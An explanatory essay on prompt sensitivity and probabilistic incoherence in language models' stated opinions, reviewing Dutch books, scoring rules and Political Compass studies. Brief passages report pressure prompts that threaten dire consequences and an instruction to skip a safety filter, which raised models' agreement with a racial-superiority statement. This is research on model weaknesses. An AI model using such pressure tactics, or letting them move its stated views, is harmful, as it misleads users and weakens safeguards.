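# Prompt sensitivity and logical inconsistency in the stated opinions of language models

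## How a model's opinions and probabilities are obtained, and what makes them consistent

Large language models are programs that continue text, and people now ask them about politics, medicine and the future. Their answers often change when a question is reworded, and their answers to related questions often conflict. Li, He and Li (2026) give an example of such conflict in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For each text and label, they asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, whether it was true that this was the label and, separately, whether it was true that this was not the label. In 196 of the 480 pairs of answers, the model answered "no" to both questions.

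One answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The researchers had read these answers from the model's probabilities for its next word. When they had the same model write down a probability for "yes" and for "no" on the same questions, it rejected both statements in only 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. Changing the method reversed the error, and it is not obvious which set of answers, if either, reflects the model's opinion.

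A model's stated opinion is the answer it gives, in words, as a choice among options or as a number, when someone asks what it thinks. Elicitation is the whole procedure for getting that answer, which covers the wording, format, context, settings and how the researcher reads the result. Prompt sensitivity is change in the answer caused by changes to the prompt (the text the model receives) that should not affect the answer.

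### Three ways to get a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At zero, the software picks the most probable token, and at one, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A chat assistant works the same way, after further training on instructions and conversations.

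A model therefore produces probabilities at every step, but they are probabilities of text. Suppose exactly one of two candidates, A and B, will win an election, and a researcher asks a model to answer yes or no to whether A will win. The model assigns 0.54 to "yes" as the next token, 0.36 to "no", and the remaining 0.10 to other ways of beginning a reply. Dividing 0.54 by 0.90, the total for the two words, gives a rescaled first-token probability of 0.60 for "yes". Li and colleagues used this method with Qwen, adding up the probabilities of all tokens among the hundred most probable that spelled "yes" or "no". The two words had a median combined share of 0.968. On questions of the form "is the label either X or Y?", however, their share fell below 0.8 in about 30% of cases, and the rescaled figure then leaves out a substantial part of what the model might have said.

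The researcher can instead ask the model for a number. The model then generates a stated probability, such as "0.6", token by token like any other text. Stated probabilities tend to be coarse. Qwen's 960 written answers in the same study took only eight distinct values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05.

A third method is to ask for a yes or no many times, at a temperature above zero, and count the answers. If "yes" or "no" is the first word of the reply and the temperature is one, the count only approximates the first-token probability and takes more computation. The count becomes a separate measurement when the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, because the first token is then just the start of the reasoning, while the count averages over the many lines of argument the model might have produced.

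These three readouts can differ even when the model makes no mistake. A forecaster who is sure that A has exactly a 60% chance of winning should write "0.6" when asked for the probability, and should answer "yes" every time when asked whether A will win, because "yes" is the better guess. The stated probability is then 0.6, while counting the answers gives 100%. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) similarly distinguishes the probability of a string of words from the probability that the statement is true. People may write some false sentences far more often than some true ones.

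A model's first-token probabilities and its written answers can disagree. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that first-token probabilities were a very poor guide to the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that the written answers were steadier when the questions changed in form. Both papers tested models that are now old, though Qwen behaved similarly in 2026. A high first-token probability also doesn't necessarily mean that the token leads to a better answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) looked at how Gemma4-31B begins its solutions to school mathematics problems. Later training had made the instruction-trained version nearly certain how to begin, with a probability of 0.995 on its most probable opening token and about three in ten million on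 the twentieth. Yet when the experimenters forced it to start with less probable tokens, it reached the right answer almost as often.

Studies also disagree on which readout best tracks the truth. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons that favoured different readouts: the written number, the token probability on less common questions, and agreement among repeated answers. It finds that the winner can change with the scoring method, even when the answers stay the same.

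None of these quantities is by definition a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, such as a voter's confidence that a candidate will win. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, which normally shows in what one infers and does as well as in what one says. A pundit may announce a probability of 0.6 out of caution while their credence stays at 0.8. Similarly, a readout might be evidence of a model's credence, if it has one, but that requires an argument. Mathematicians often use the word more loosely. In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) call any listed estimate a credence, regardless of its source.

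### The rules of probability

The numbers a model gives for a set of events are coherent if at least one probability distribution assigns those same numbers to the events. A probability distribution must satisfy the axioms Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933: no probability is negative, an event that is certain has probability 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Hess and Levine give a weather example, in which the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy".

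Tests of language models mostly use consequences of the axioms. In the table, A and B stand for each candidate winning, and T stands for turnout rising.

| Rule | Formula | In the election |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | 60% for A leaves 40% for B |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(T) − 1 ≤ P(A and T) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(T) | "A wins and turnout rises" cannot be likelier than "A wins" |
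| Additivity | P(A or T) = P(A) + P(T) − P(A and T) | A and B cannot both win and one of them must, so P(A) + P(B) = 1 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(T) × P(A given T) + P(not T) × P(A given not T) | If T has 50%, and A has 70% with higher turnout and 30% without, A must have 50% overall |
| Bayes' theorem | P(T given A) = P(A given T) × P(T) ÷ P(A) | With the same figures, 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 70% |

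Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example of probabilities that violate additivity. In separate sessions, they asked a model about the next day's return on a share. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a return in one range and 0.3833 for the adjoining range. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the two ranges combined.

Violations of total probability are harder to spot, because each answer can look reasonable alone. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, showed DeepSeek V4-Pro a table of 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, some charged slowly and some fast. He asked for the chance that a battery picked at random would keep its capacity if it were charged slowly. The model answered 0.6735. In separate calls, it correctly put the older line's share at 0.54 and the newer line's at 0.46, and it gave the right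 success rates for slow charging within each line, 110 of 139 and 22 of 57. Weighting those rates by those shares gives 0.605. The model's 0.6735 was the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the older line, where slow charging worked well.

Coherence is a property of a set of answers. If a model gives only a probability for A, any number between 0 and 1 is coherent. Asking more questions can expose conflicts between its answers, and any conflict already found remains.

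### Dutch books and certain errors

Suppose now that the model gives each candidate 60%. If its probabilities are treated as prices, a ticket that pays $1 if A wins is priced at 60 cents, and so is the same ticket for B. A trader who sells the model one ticket on each candidate takes in $1.20 and pays out $1.00 whoever wins, for a certain gain of $0.20. If the model had instead given each candidate 40%, the trader could have bought both tickets for 80 cents and collected $1.00. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the forecaster's own prices and certain to lose the forecaster money. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 60–60 example to introduce its tests of models.

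The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that such bets exist exactly when the numbers are incoherent. Let a forecaster state probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for events E₁, …, Eₙ. Write Eᵢ(ω) for 1 if event Eᵢ happens in outcome ω and 0 if it does not. A bet with stake bᵢ on Eᵢ then earns bᵢ(Eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The theorem is that the following two statements are equivalent:

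- No choice of stakes b₁, …, bₙ makes the sum Σ bᵢ(Eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ) positive in every outcome ω.
- There is a probability distribution P with P(Eᵢ) = pᵢ for every i.

Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the absence of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, is both necessary and sufficient for coherence. If no Dutch book can be made against a model's probabilities, no further test of those same probabilities can show that they are incoherent.

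The size of the best Dutch book also measures how incoherent the model's probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar compute the largest gain a trader can guarantee per unit staked, which they call the arbitrage profit. In the election example, the trader stakes two dollars' worth of tickets to gain $0.20, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10. The model would also have to move each of its probabilities by 0.10, from 0.60 to 0.50, to reach the nearest coherent pair. Paleka and colleagues use a different betting scheme that weighs errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, so their figures can't be compared with Andrews and Sarkar's. On their scale, the 60–60 forecast scores about 0.04, four times the level at which they count a check as failed.

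A language model has no money to lose, and nobody can trade on the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, so the betting is just a way to measure incoherence. Another argument for coherence uses error instead of bets. We can score each forecast by its squared distance from the truth, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Whoever wins, the forecast of 60% for each candidate has a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and a forecast of 50% for each has a total error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. We can therefore tell that the second forecast will do better without knowing anything about the election.

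Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, whose journal version appeared in 2009, proved that this always happens. Their result holds for any proper scoring rule, meaning a continuous penalty that a forecaster minimises, in expectation, only by announcing the probability he or she really has in mind. In symbols, a penalty s is proper if, for every true opinion p, the expected penalty p·s(1, x) + (1 − p)·s(0, x) is smallest at the announcement x = p and nowhere else. Let S(f, ω) be the total penalty of forecast f in outcome ω. Then:

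- If f is incoherent, there is a coherent forecast g with S(g, ω) < S(f, ω) in every outcome ω.
- If f is coherent, no other forecast g has S(g, ω) ≤ S(f, ω) in every outcome ω.

The reason can be seen on a graph with the probability for A on one axis and the probability for B on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line. Moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both outcomes. The squared length of that move is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the difference between 0.52 and 0.50. With more events, the coherent forecasts form a many-sided solid instead of a line, and the same argument applies.

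This advantage depends on the scoring rule being proper. Plain absolute error is not proper, and under it the forecasts (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) both score 1.0 whoever wins. Under proper rules, the betting test and the accuracy test pick out the same forecasts. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) gives this equivalence for conditional probabilities as well.

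### Three kinds of inconsistency

People who call a model "inconsistent" may mean that it gives different answers to the same prompt, that it gives different answers to rewordings of a question, or that its answers to logically related questions conflict, as in the election example.

When a model answers an identical prompt differently, the variation comes from the random choice of tokens and from the system that serves the model. A little variation is harmless. Paleka and colleagues remark that nobody would reject an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another, so they designed their score to rise gradually. Repeatable answers are also not necessarily coherent. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, 95% of the answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were identical across five runs, yet its answers to related questions became less coherent when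 the prompt included an irrelevant note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way."

Rewording a question can change a model's stated probability enough to change what a user should do. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on artificial problems with exactly computable answers. In one problem, the correct probability was about 0.694. Jev returned 0.84 when the problem was phrased as a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when it was phrased as a choice between two options. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, a user should decline at 0.84 but answer at 0.97.

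The election example shows that these failures can occur separately. A model that gives each candidate a 60% chance on every run and under every wording is steady but incoherent, because its probabilities add up to 120%. Another model's answers might vary between 40% and 60% for each candidate as the wording changes, with an average of 50% for both. Its averages would be coherent, but many individual pairs of its answers would conflict, so one conflicting pair isn't enough to distinguish it from the first model.

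Potash separates rewording noise from persistent incoherence by asking a subset of his questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…". He models the observed discrepancy between related answers to these questions as μ + e, where μ stays the same across wordings and e changes with them. The variation in e is rewording noise. The discrepancy that remains after subtracting this noise is persistent incoherence, which asking again will not remove.

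Tests of rewording and tests of logical consistency can't be fully separated, because a logically related question has to use different words. A rewording test is also a coherence test, since two sentences with the same meaning describe the same event and must have the same probability. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. But its probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same when there are only three labels, also differed by 0.060, so some of the apparent failure with negation may be sensitivity to phrasing.

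### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherent probabilities can still be poor forecasts. A forecast of 90% for A and 10% for B satisfies every axiom, but if B wins, its squared error is 1.62, against 0.52 for an incoherent forecast of 60% for each. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower error whichever outcome occurs. Here, 50% for each is one such forecast, but the theorem does not imply that every coherent forecast does better. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is dogmatic and probably wrong, but nobody can make a Dutch book against the forecast. Li and colleagues note that a model could pass their entire battery without reading the texts, by answering 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to every question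 about its complement.

Answers can therefore agree with each other and still be wrong. In Chen and Li's problem, Jev's two figures were 0.13 apart. Their average error had to be at least 0.065, half that gap, wherever the true value lay. It was actually about 0.21. If Jev had answered 0.97 both times, the answers would have agreed, but the average error would have been larger. Chen and Li compared four systems and found that disagreement between the two formats accounted for only 11 to 52% of the average error.

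Calibration is a property of many forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 60% chance, about 60% of them should happen. A model can be calibrated and still contradict itself. Suppose it gives every incumbent a 60% chance of re-election, and 60% of incumbents win. It is perfectly calibrated on that question. If it also gives every challenger a 60% chance, its probabilities for each race add up to more than 100%, which is incoherent, but an evaluator who asks only about incumbents will not detect this. Researchers can check coherence on a single case without knowing the outcome, which is why they like these checks for questions about the distant future.

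### What the number reports

De Finetti's theorem applies to any list of numbers, whatever their source. Hess and Levine use the same mathematics for one person's conflicting estimates and for merging several experts' forecasts. Inconsistent numbers can therefore come from people who disagree with each other, as well as from one person who contradicts himself. For example, if A's campaign manager gives A a 60% chance and B's campaign manager gives B a 60% chance, a trader who deals with both can make 20 cents, even though neither manager has contradicted himself.

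A language model's two 60% answers contradict each other only if both express the opinion of a single holder. Andrews therefore recommends testing a model within one fixed role, since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Hess and Levine suggest that one might say a model "has beliefs" about a set of claims when estimates drawn from its internal states are nearly coherent as a set. Andrews and Sarkar are more reserved and treat coherence as a property of the responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

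Views differ on what, if anything, a model is reporting when it writes "60%". One view is that the wording of the question produces the number, and the model had no opinion to report. Another is that the number belongs to a persona, the character or role in which the model answers, and a different persona may well give a different number. A third is that the model has something like a degree of belief, which it reports imperfectly, as people do when they put numbers on their own beliefs.

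## The view that the wording of the question produces the opinion

Some researchers doubt that a language model has an opinion before it is asked, in the way that pollsters assume a voter already has some view about taxes. They argue that when a model picks "agree" from a list of options, the choice depends so heavily on the list, the instruction and the phrasing that it reflects the questionnaire more than the model.

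The cautious version of this view is that a model's answer to a survey question poorly predicts what it will say when someone raises the same issue in another way. The bolder version is that the model has no opinion on the issue until a prompt produces one. Researchers who run these tests mostly defend the cautious version, but their results are also the main evidence for the bolder one.

### The Political Compass Test

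Researchers have often used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent must answer "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website scores the answers on two scales from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

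In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given this test to language models. In ten of them, the prompt pressed the model to pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without that pressure. Zephyr, an open model, and three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth GPT model picked one once. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to choose on about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that made no choice, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

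Some earlier researchers defended forcing a model to choose an option as a way to reveal its hidden biases. Röttger and colleagues reply that if a model takes a side only when forced, its choice is weak evidence about the model. Compliance also varied with the instruction and the model. They tried four instructions, ranging from a plain request to answer only with the option's label to a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 hardly ever chose an option under any of them, while GPT-3.5 chose one at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences.

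Next, the researchers wrote ten versions of the opening question, asking for the model's "opinion", "view", "thoughts" and so on, and kept everything else the same. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Two of the phrasings put GPT-3.5 at (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4) on the compass. These points are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the test's own website in 2020.

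Finally, the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing or disagreeing, and its labels matched human judgements almost perfectly. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when given options but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any proposition.

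If the answers had no basis, some should have changed in each direction. The one-sided pattern suggests that a list of options makes these models more likely to agree with a proposition whatever it says, or that free text makes them more likely to disagree. Survey researchers call the first tendency acquiescence when they see it in people. One of the 12 earlier studies fits this explanation. When Hartmann and colleagues (2023) negated the propositions, GPT-3.5 scored much closer to the political centre. A model that tends to agree with both a statement and its negation would produce this result, because the two answers partly cancel in the score.

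Option order has a similar effect. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, to 43 models. According to Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's summary in *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), the answers showed ordering biases and were spread more evenly across the options than people's answers are. A respondent with no opinion who picked at random would also spread their answers evenly. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a similar conclusion about tests of cultural values, where models' preferences shifted with the format of the question.

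### Which changes move answers most

Later studies have measured the effects of different prompt changes separately. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero on three sets of questions that have correct answers and three questionnaires on politics and values, including the Political Compass Test. They measured consistency on each question as the share of prompt versions that get the model's most common answer, so a model that answers "agree" to nine out of ten versions scores 0.9.

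| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Across all seven changes, consistency averaged 0.849 on the questions with correct answers and 0.787 on the opinion questions. Rewording had a fairly small effect. New labels and layouts, which keep the same wording, changed more answers, and reordering the options changed the most.

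The figures for option order may be too low, however. If a model always chooses "agree", but "agree" moves from option C to option B, a score that compares letters will count two different answers. Kamal and colleagues say that they translated answers back to the original options after changing the labels, but they don't describe doing so after changing the order. The score of 0.485 on questions with correct answers also raises doubt, because a model that can identify the correct answer should usually do so wherever it appears in the list. Without option order, the averages rise to 0.91 for questions with correct answers and 0.86 for opinions.

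Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, estimate the effect of order more cautiously, because they also measured how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. They described a real survey respondent's age, sex, politics and other traits, and asked a model to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Running the identical prompt twice changed 1.1% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.6% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversing the order of the options changed 9.8% and 10.8%, respectively. Describing the same person in a sentence instead of a list changed about 9%.

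On questions from the World Values Survey, reversing the order of the answer options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers and 22.6% of Haiku's. Many of those questions use a ten-point scale, so some of the changes may be as small as a move from 6 to 7. The models were also predicting someone else's answers, so the size of the effect might differ when a model answers for itself.

Even a small preference for one answer position can look like a political opinion. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the scoring formula of the Political Compass Test by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. They could then calculate that a respondent who, without reading the propositions, always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about (0.0, +4.36), well inside the authoritarian half of the compass.

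Debevc and colleagues then tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, drawing 300 combinations of language, introductory text, instruction, option order and other features for each model. Language was one of the strongest influences, and often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Röttger and colleagues reported a shift of about 3 points between two phrasings for GPT-3.5, but that is the gap between two of their most distant results, while Debevc and colleagues' figure is for a typical shift.

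One of their introductory texts told the model to accept each statement's premise without applying a safety filter. In a version of the test where models first wrote a free reply, this text raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. This is weak evidence for the wording view, though, because the model may have been following the instruction to go along with the statement, as a person might. Prompt sensitivity concerns changes to a prompt that should not affect the answer, and an instruction to accept the premise should affect it.

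Personality questionnaires allow finer measurement because the answers are ratings. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, had models rate from 1 to 5 how well 71 statements applied to them, and repeated this with the statements in 250 different orders. Larger models gave steadier ratings, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. A model with an average near that level could therefore be giving most statements the same rating nearly every time, though its ratings might still vary widely on a few.

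The order of the statements mattered only when the prompt included the model's earlier answers. In that case, reordering the statements changes more than the prompt's form, since it gives the model a different conversation to be consistent with. Including the earlier answers made ratings steadier in the four models with 50 billion parameters or more, and much less steady in the 19 smaller ones.

It is unclear whether reasoning before answering makes opinions steadier. Tosato and colleagues found that ratings varied more when models, including Qwen 3 models, reasoned first. Debevc and colleagues found that Qwen 3's positions on the compass varied less in its thinking mode, where the area over which a model's positions were scattered was typically about half as large. Both results can be right, because a compass position adds up the answers to dozens of propositions, so changes in opposite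 directions can cancel out, while Tosato and colleagues looked at each statement separately. The thinking mode also moved the models' average position 0.33 points to the left, so it shifted the stated opinions as well as reducing their scatter.

### From an unstable answer to no opinion

A small change in a model's probabilities can change its answer. If a model choosing between "agree" and "disagree" gives "agree" a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another, its answer at temperature zero switches from "agree" to "disagree". At temperature one, the share of "agree" answers would fall by only ten percentage points. Röttger and colleagues and Kamal and colleagues used temperature zero, as did Tosato and colleagues in most of their tests.

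Debevc and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with a standard formula. Let C be a model's coordinate on one axis of the compass, and s the version of the prompt. Then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]).

The first term is the average variation when the prompt stays the same, which comes from the model spreading its probability over several options. The second term, prompt sensitivity, is the variation in the average coordinate across prompts. For the four largest models, lowering the temperature reduced the first term and increased the second, while the total hardly changed. So some of what looks like sensitivity to wording at temperature zero is indecision already present under each wording.

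An undecided person can still have an opinion, such as a slight lean towards a policy or a view that both sides have good arguments. But indecision limits what we can conclude from a model's answer. If a model is split 55 to 45, reporting that it "agrees" is misleading even if it gives that answer every time.

The claim that the form of the prompt alone decides a model's answers can be tested more directly by averaging over many forms. If the claim is true, the propositions should have no effect on the average. Debevc and colleagues reversed the options and their labels in a balanced way, and counted how often a model's preferred answer moved it towards the libertarian left, the direction that earlier studies had reported. A model whose answers did not depend on the propositions would move in that direction exactly half the time.

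The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.50 on both axes, so its position near the centre of the compass is not evidence of moderate politics. Scores rose with size in both the Gemma and Qwen families. The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.71 on economic propositions and 0.70 on social ones, and the largest Qwen model reached 0.67 and 0.69. The view that wording produces the opinion fits the smallest model well, but in the larger models the content of the proposition clearly affects the answer.

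These averages do not show whether a model gives the same answer to the same proposition each time. A model would score 0.70 whether it leaned left on the same 70% of the propositions under every prompt or on a different 70% each time. In earlier results from Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did not contradict itself across ten phrasings on 39 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did not on 48. If each answer had been a coin toss between agreement and disagreement, the chance of ten matching answers would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so we would expect a contradiction on practically every proposition.

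A model can lack an opinion without answering at random. A model that agreed with everything would never contradict itself across these phrasings, but its answers would not be evidence of any political opinion. Evidence for an opinion therefore has to show both that the answer stays the same when the phrasing changes and that it changes when the proposition does. Röttger and colleagues conclude that their models fall between a single stable character and a random draw from many opinions, and that the balance differs from one proposition to the next.

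Questions with correct answers also give a reason not to infer too quickly from unstable answers that the wording produces the opinion. Kamal and colleagues found that models changed their answers to those questions too, and nearly as often as on opinion questions when only the wording changed. Few people would conclude that a model has no information about a scientific fact because it gives the wrong answer in one phrasing out of ten. Researchers can check whether the usual answer to a factual question is right, but for opinions they need some other way to decide whether the usual answer deserves more weight than the exceptions.

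### How much of the instability comes from the scoring

Some of the measured instability may come from how researchers read the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) makes this argument about standard tests of ability. Many such tests compare token probabilities or look for an exact string, so they can miss a correct answer that the model phrases differently. When another model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the scores varied much less from prompt to prompt.

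Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, provide similar evidence from political surveys. They had ten open models predict the answers of real respondents in the United States and Germany, and compared eight ways of getting an answer. They showed the options in full or with letters, in the original or reverse order. They measured how well a model's answers agreed across these formats using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

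For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers read the first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to write out one of the valid options, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text. The models, questions and option formats were the same throughout, so much of the apparent instability depended on how the researchers obtained the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, among others, used first-token probabilities, so their results may exaggerate how unstable the models' written answers would have been.

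The better readouts did not help the smallest models. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, agreement was 0.34 with first-token probabilities and 0.20 with classified free text. The high agreement for larger models may also be partly due to the task. The prompts described the respondents in detail, and a description that mentions someone's party makes their vote easy to predict under any format. Without such a description, a model's answers might be less consistent.

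The way answers are scored cannot explain all of the inconsistency. In the free-text test by Röttger and colleagues, the classifier was at least 99% accurate, but Mistral took both sides on 10 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. Chen and colleagues also used written answers, and reversing the options still changed about one in ten answers.

Other researchers have found models' answers much more consistent than the critics did. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, languages, and multiple-choice and open formats, and judged the models relatively consistent on all of them. The models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. A model can therefore be consistent on average and still give unstable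 answers to the questions that political surveys ask. The models' answers may also reflect real disagreement in the texts they learned from, in which case instability on euthanasia would suggest ambivalence rather than ignorance.

### The comparison with people

People's answers also depend on wording. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy. Only 46% of a similar group said yes when asked whether the country should forbid such speeches. Not allowing something is the same as forbidding it, so presumably at least 16% of people would have given conflicting answers if they had answered each question without having heard the other.

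Röttger and colleagues accept that people are somewhat sensitive to wording but say that models are clearly much more sensitive. They did not test their ten phrasings on people, and the comparison is hard to make. Rugg's 16% is larger than the roughly 10% of answers that changed in Chen and colleagues' test on American attitudes. But his example is famous because the effect is so large, and "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Swapping "opinion" for "view" is a much milder change and probably wouldn't lead many people to reverse their position on sex outside marriage.

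Experiments on people and on models also differ in design. Survey researchers usually give each wording to a different group, because people remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. They then compare percentages, which hides changes that cancel out. A model that starts a new conversation has no memory of the last one, so researchers can count every change. A fair comparison would need people to answer many rewordings of the same question without remembering their earlier answers. Long gaps between interviews come closest, but people may change their minds in the meantime.

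Political scientists have argued over how to interpret such changes. Philip Converse (1964) found that many Americans gave different answers to the same political questions when interviewers returned two years later, seemingly at random. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion on those issues. Christopher Achen (1975) analysed the same kind of data and argued that most people had fairly stable attitudes, but that vague questions with a few fixed options measured them badly.

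Unstable answers alone could not settle that dispute, and they can't settle the one about language models either. In the human case, it helped to have a statistical model of the errors, which predicts how answers should vary if there is a stable attitude behind them. Researchers can collect far more repeated answers from a language model than from any voter, and they control every word of the prompt. Potash, for example, uses this advantage to separate the noise caused by rewording from persistent incoherence.

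### What would count against the view

The cautious claim would be much weaker if questionnaire answers predicted what models say in ordinary use. In Röttger and colleagues' test, the usual multiple-choice answer was the opposite of the usual free-text answer on about a third of the propositions. If that share were close to zero in current models, across several kinds of writing task, a questionnaire would be a reasonable shortcut. Ahnert and colleagues found high agreement between option formats, which is encouraging, but they compared each readout only with itself, so their result does not show that questionnaire answers predict ordinary use.

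The bold claim is already hard to maintain for larger models, whose answers depend on the proposition even after researchers balance the order and labels of the options. It would fail outright for a given issue if the model took the same side under every paraphrase, order and format, and reversed its answer when the proposition was negated. The negation rules out a model that agrees with everything. Answers can change even when the same prompt is repeated, so a suitable standard is that these variations change answers no more often than repetition does. Reversing the options changed about 10% of answers from the two Claude models that Chen and colleagues tested, and would have to change only 1 to 3% to meet this standard. None of the studies described here combines all these checks on the same contested propositions.

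The bold claim would be supported if, after balancing order and labels, a large model's answers on an issue were no more related to the proposition than those of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. That may well be true of some issues and false of others, so a single verdict on whether "models have opinions" would hide the difference.

Even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, it would be unclear whose opinion they express. Röttger and colleagues point out that developers train chat assistants towards particular default positions and behaviour. A model might therefore answer consistently because it has learned to play one character well, and give quite different but equally consistent answers when prompted to play another.

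## The view that the opinion belongs to the role the model is playing

Some researchers think the prompt determines which character a language model plays, and that any opinion in the reply belongs to that character. On this view, when two prompts get opposite answers, the model may have played two characters, each with a settled opinion. That would not be a contradiction, just as a novelist does not contradict herself by writing one character who supports the death penalty and another who opposes it.

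### From predicting text to playing characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) begins by explaining how developers can turn a text predictor into a chat assistant. They place a hidden passage before the user's first message that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues the text with whatever such an assistant would plausibly say. The user's messages also become part of the text, so the user can change the character, on purpose or by accident. The novels, screenplays and interviews in the training data supply many possible characters.

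Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance, and illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. Suppose a model says it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions, and finally names the object. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The model didn't choose an object at the start, and each answer narrowed the set of objects it could still name. They think characters work the same way. A prompt that reveals little about the speaker leaves many characters possible, so even the same prompt might draw different opinions on different runs. They note that a model can, however, commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue, an exception that matters more now that many models reason before they answer.

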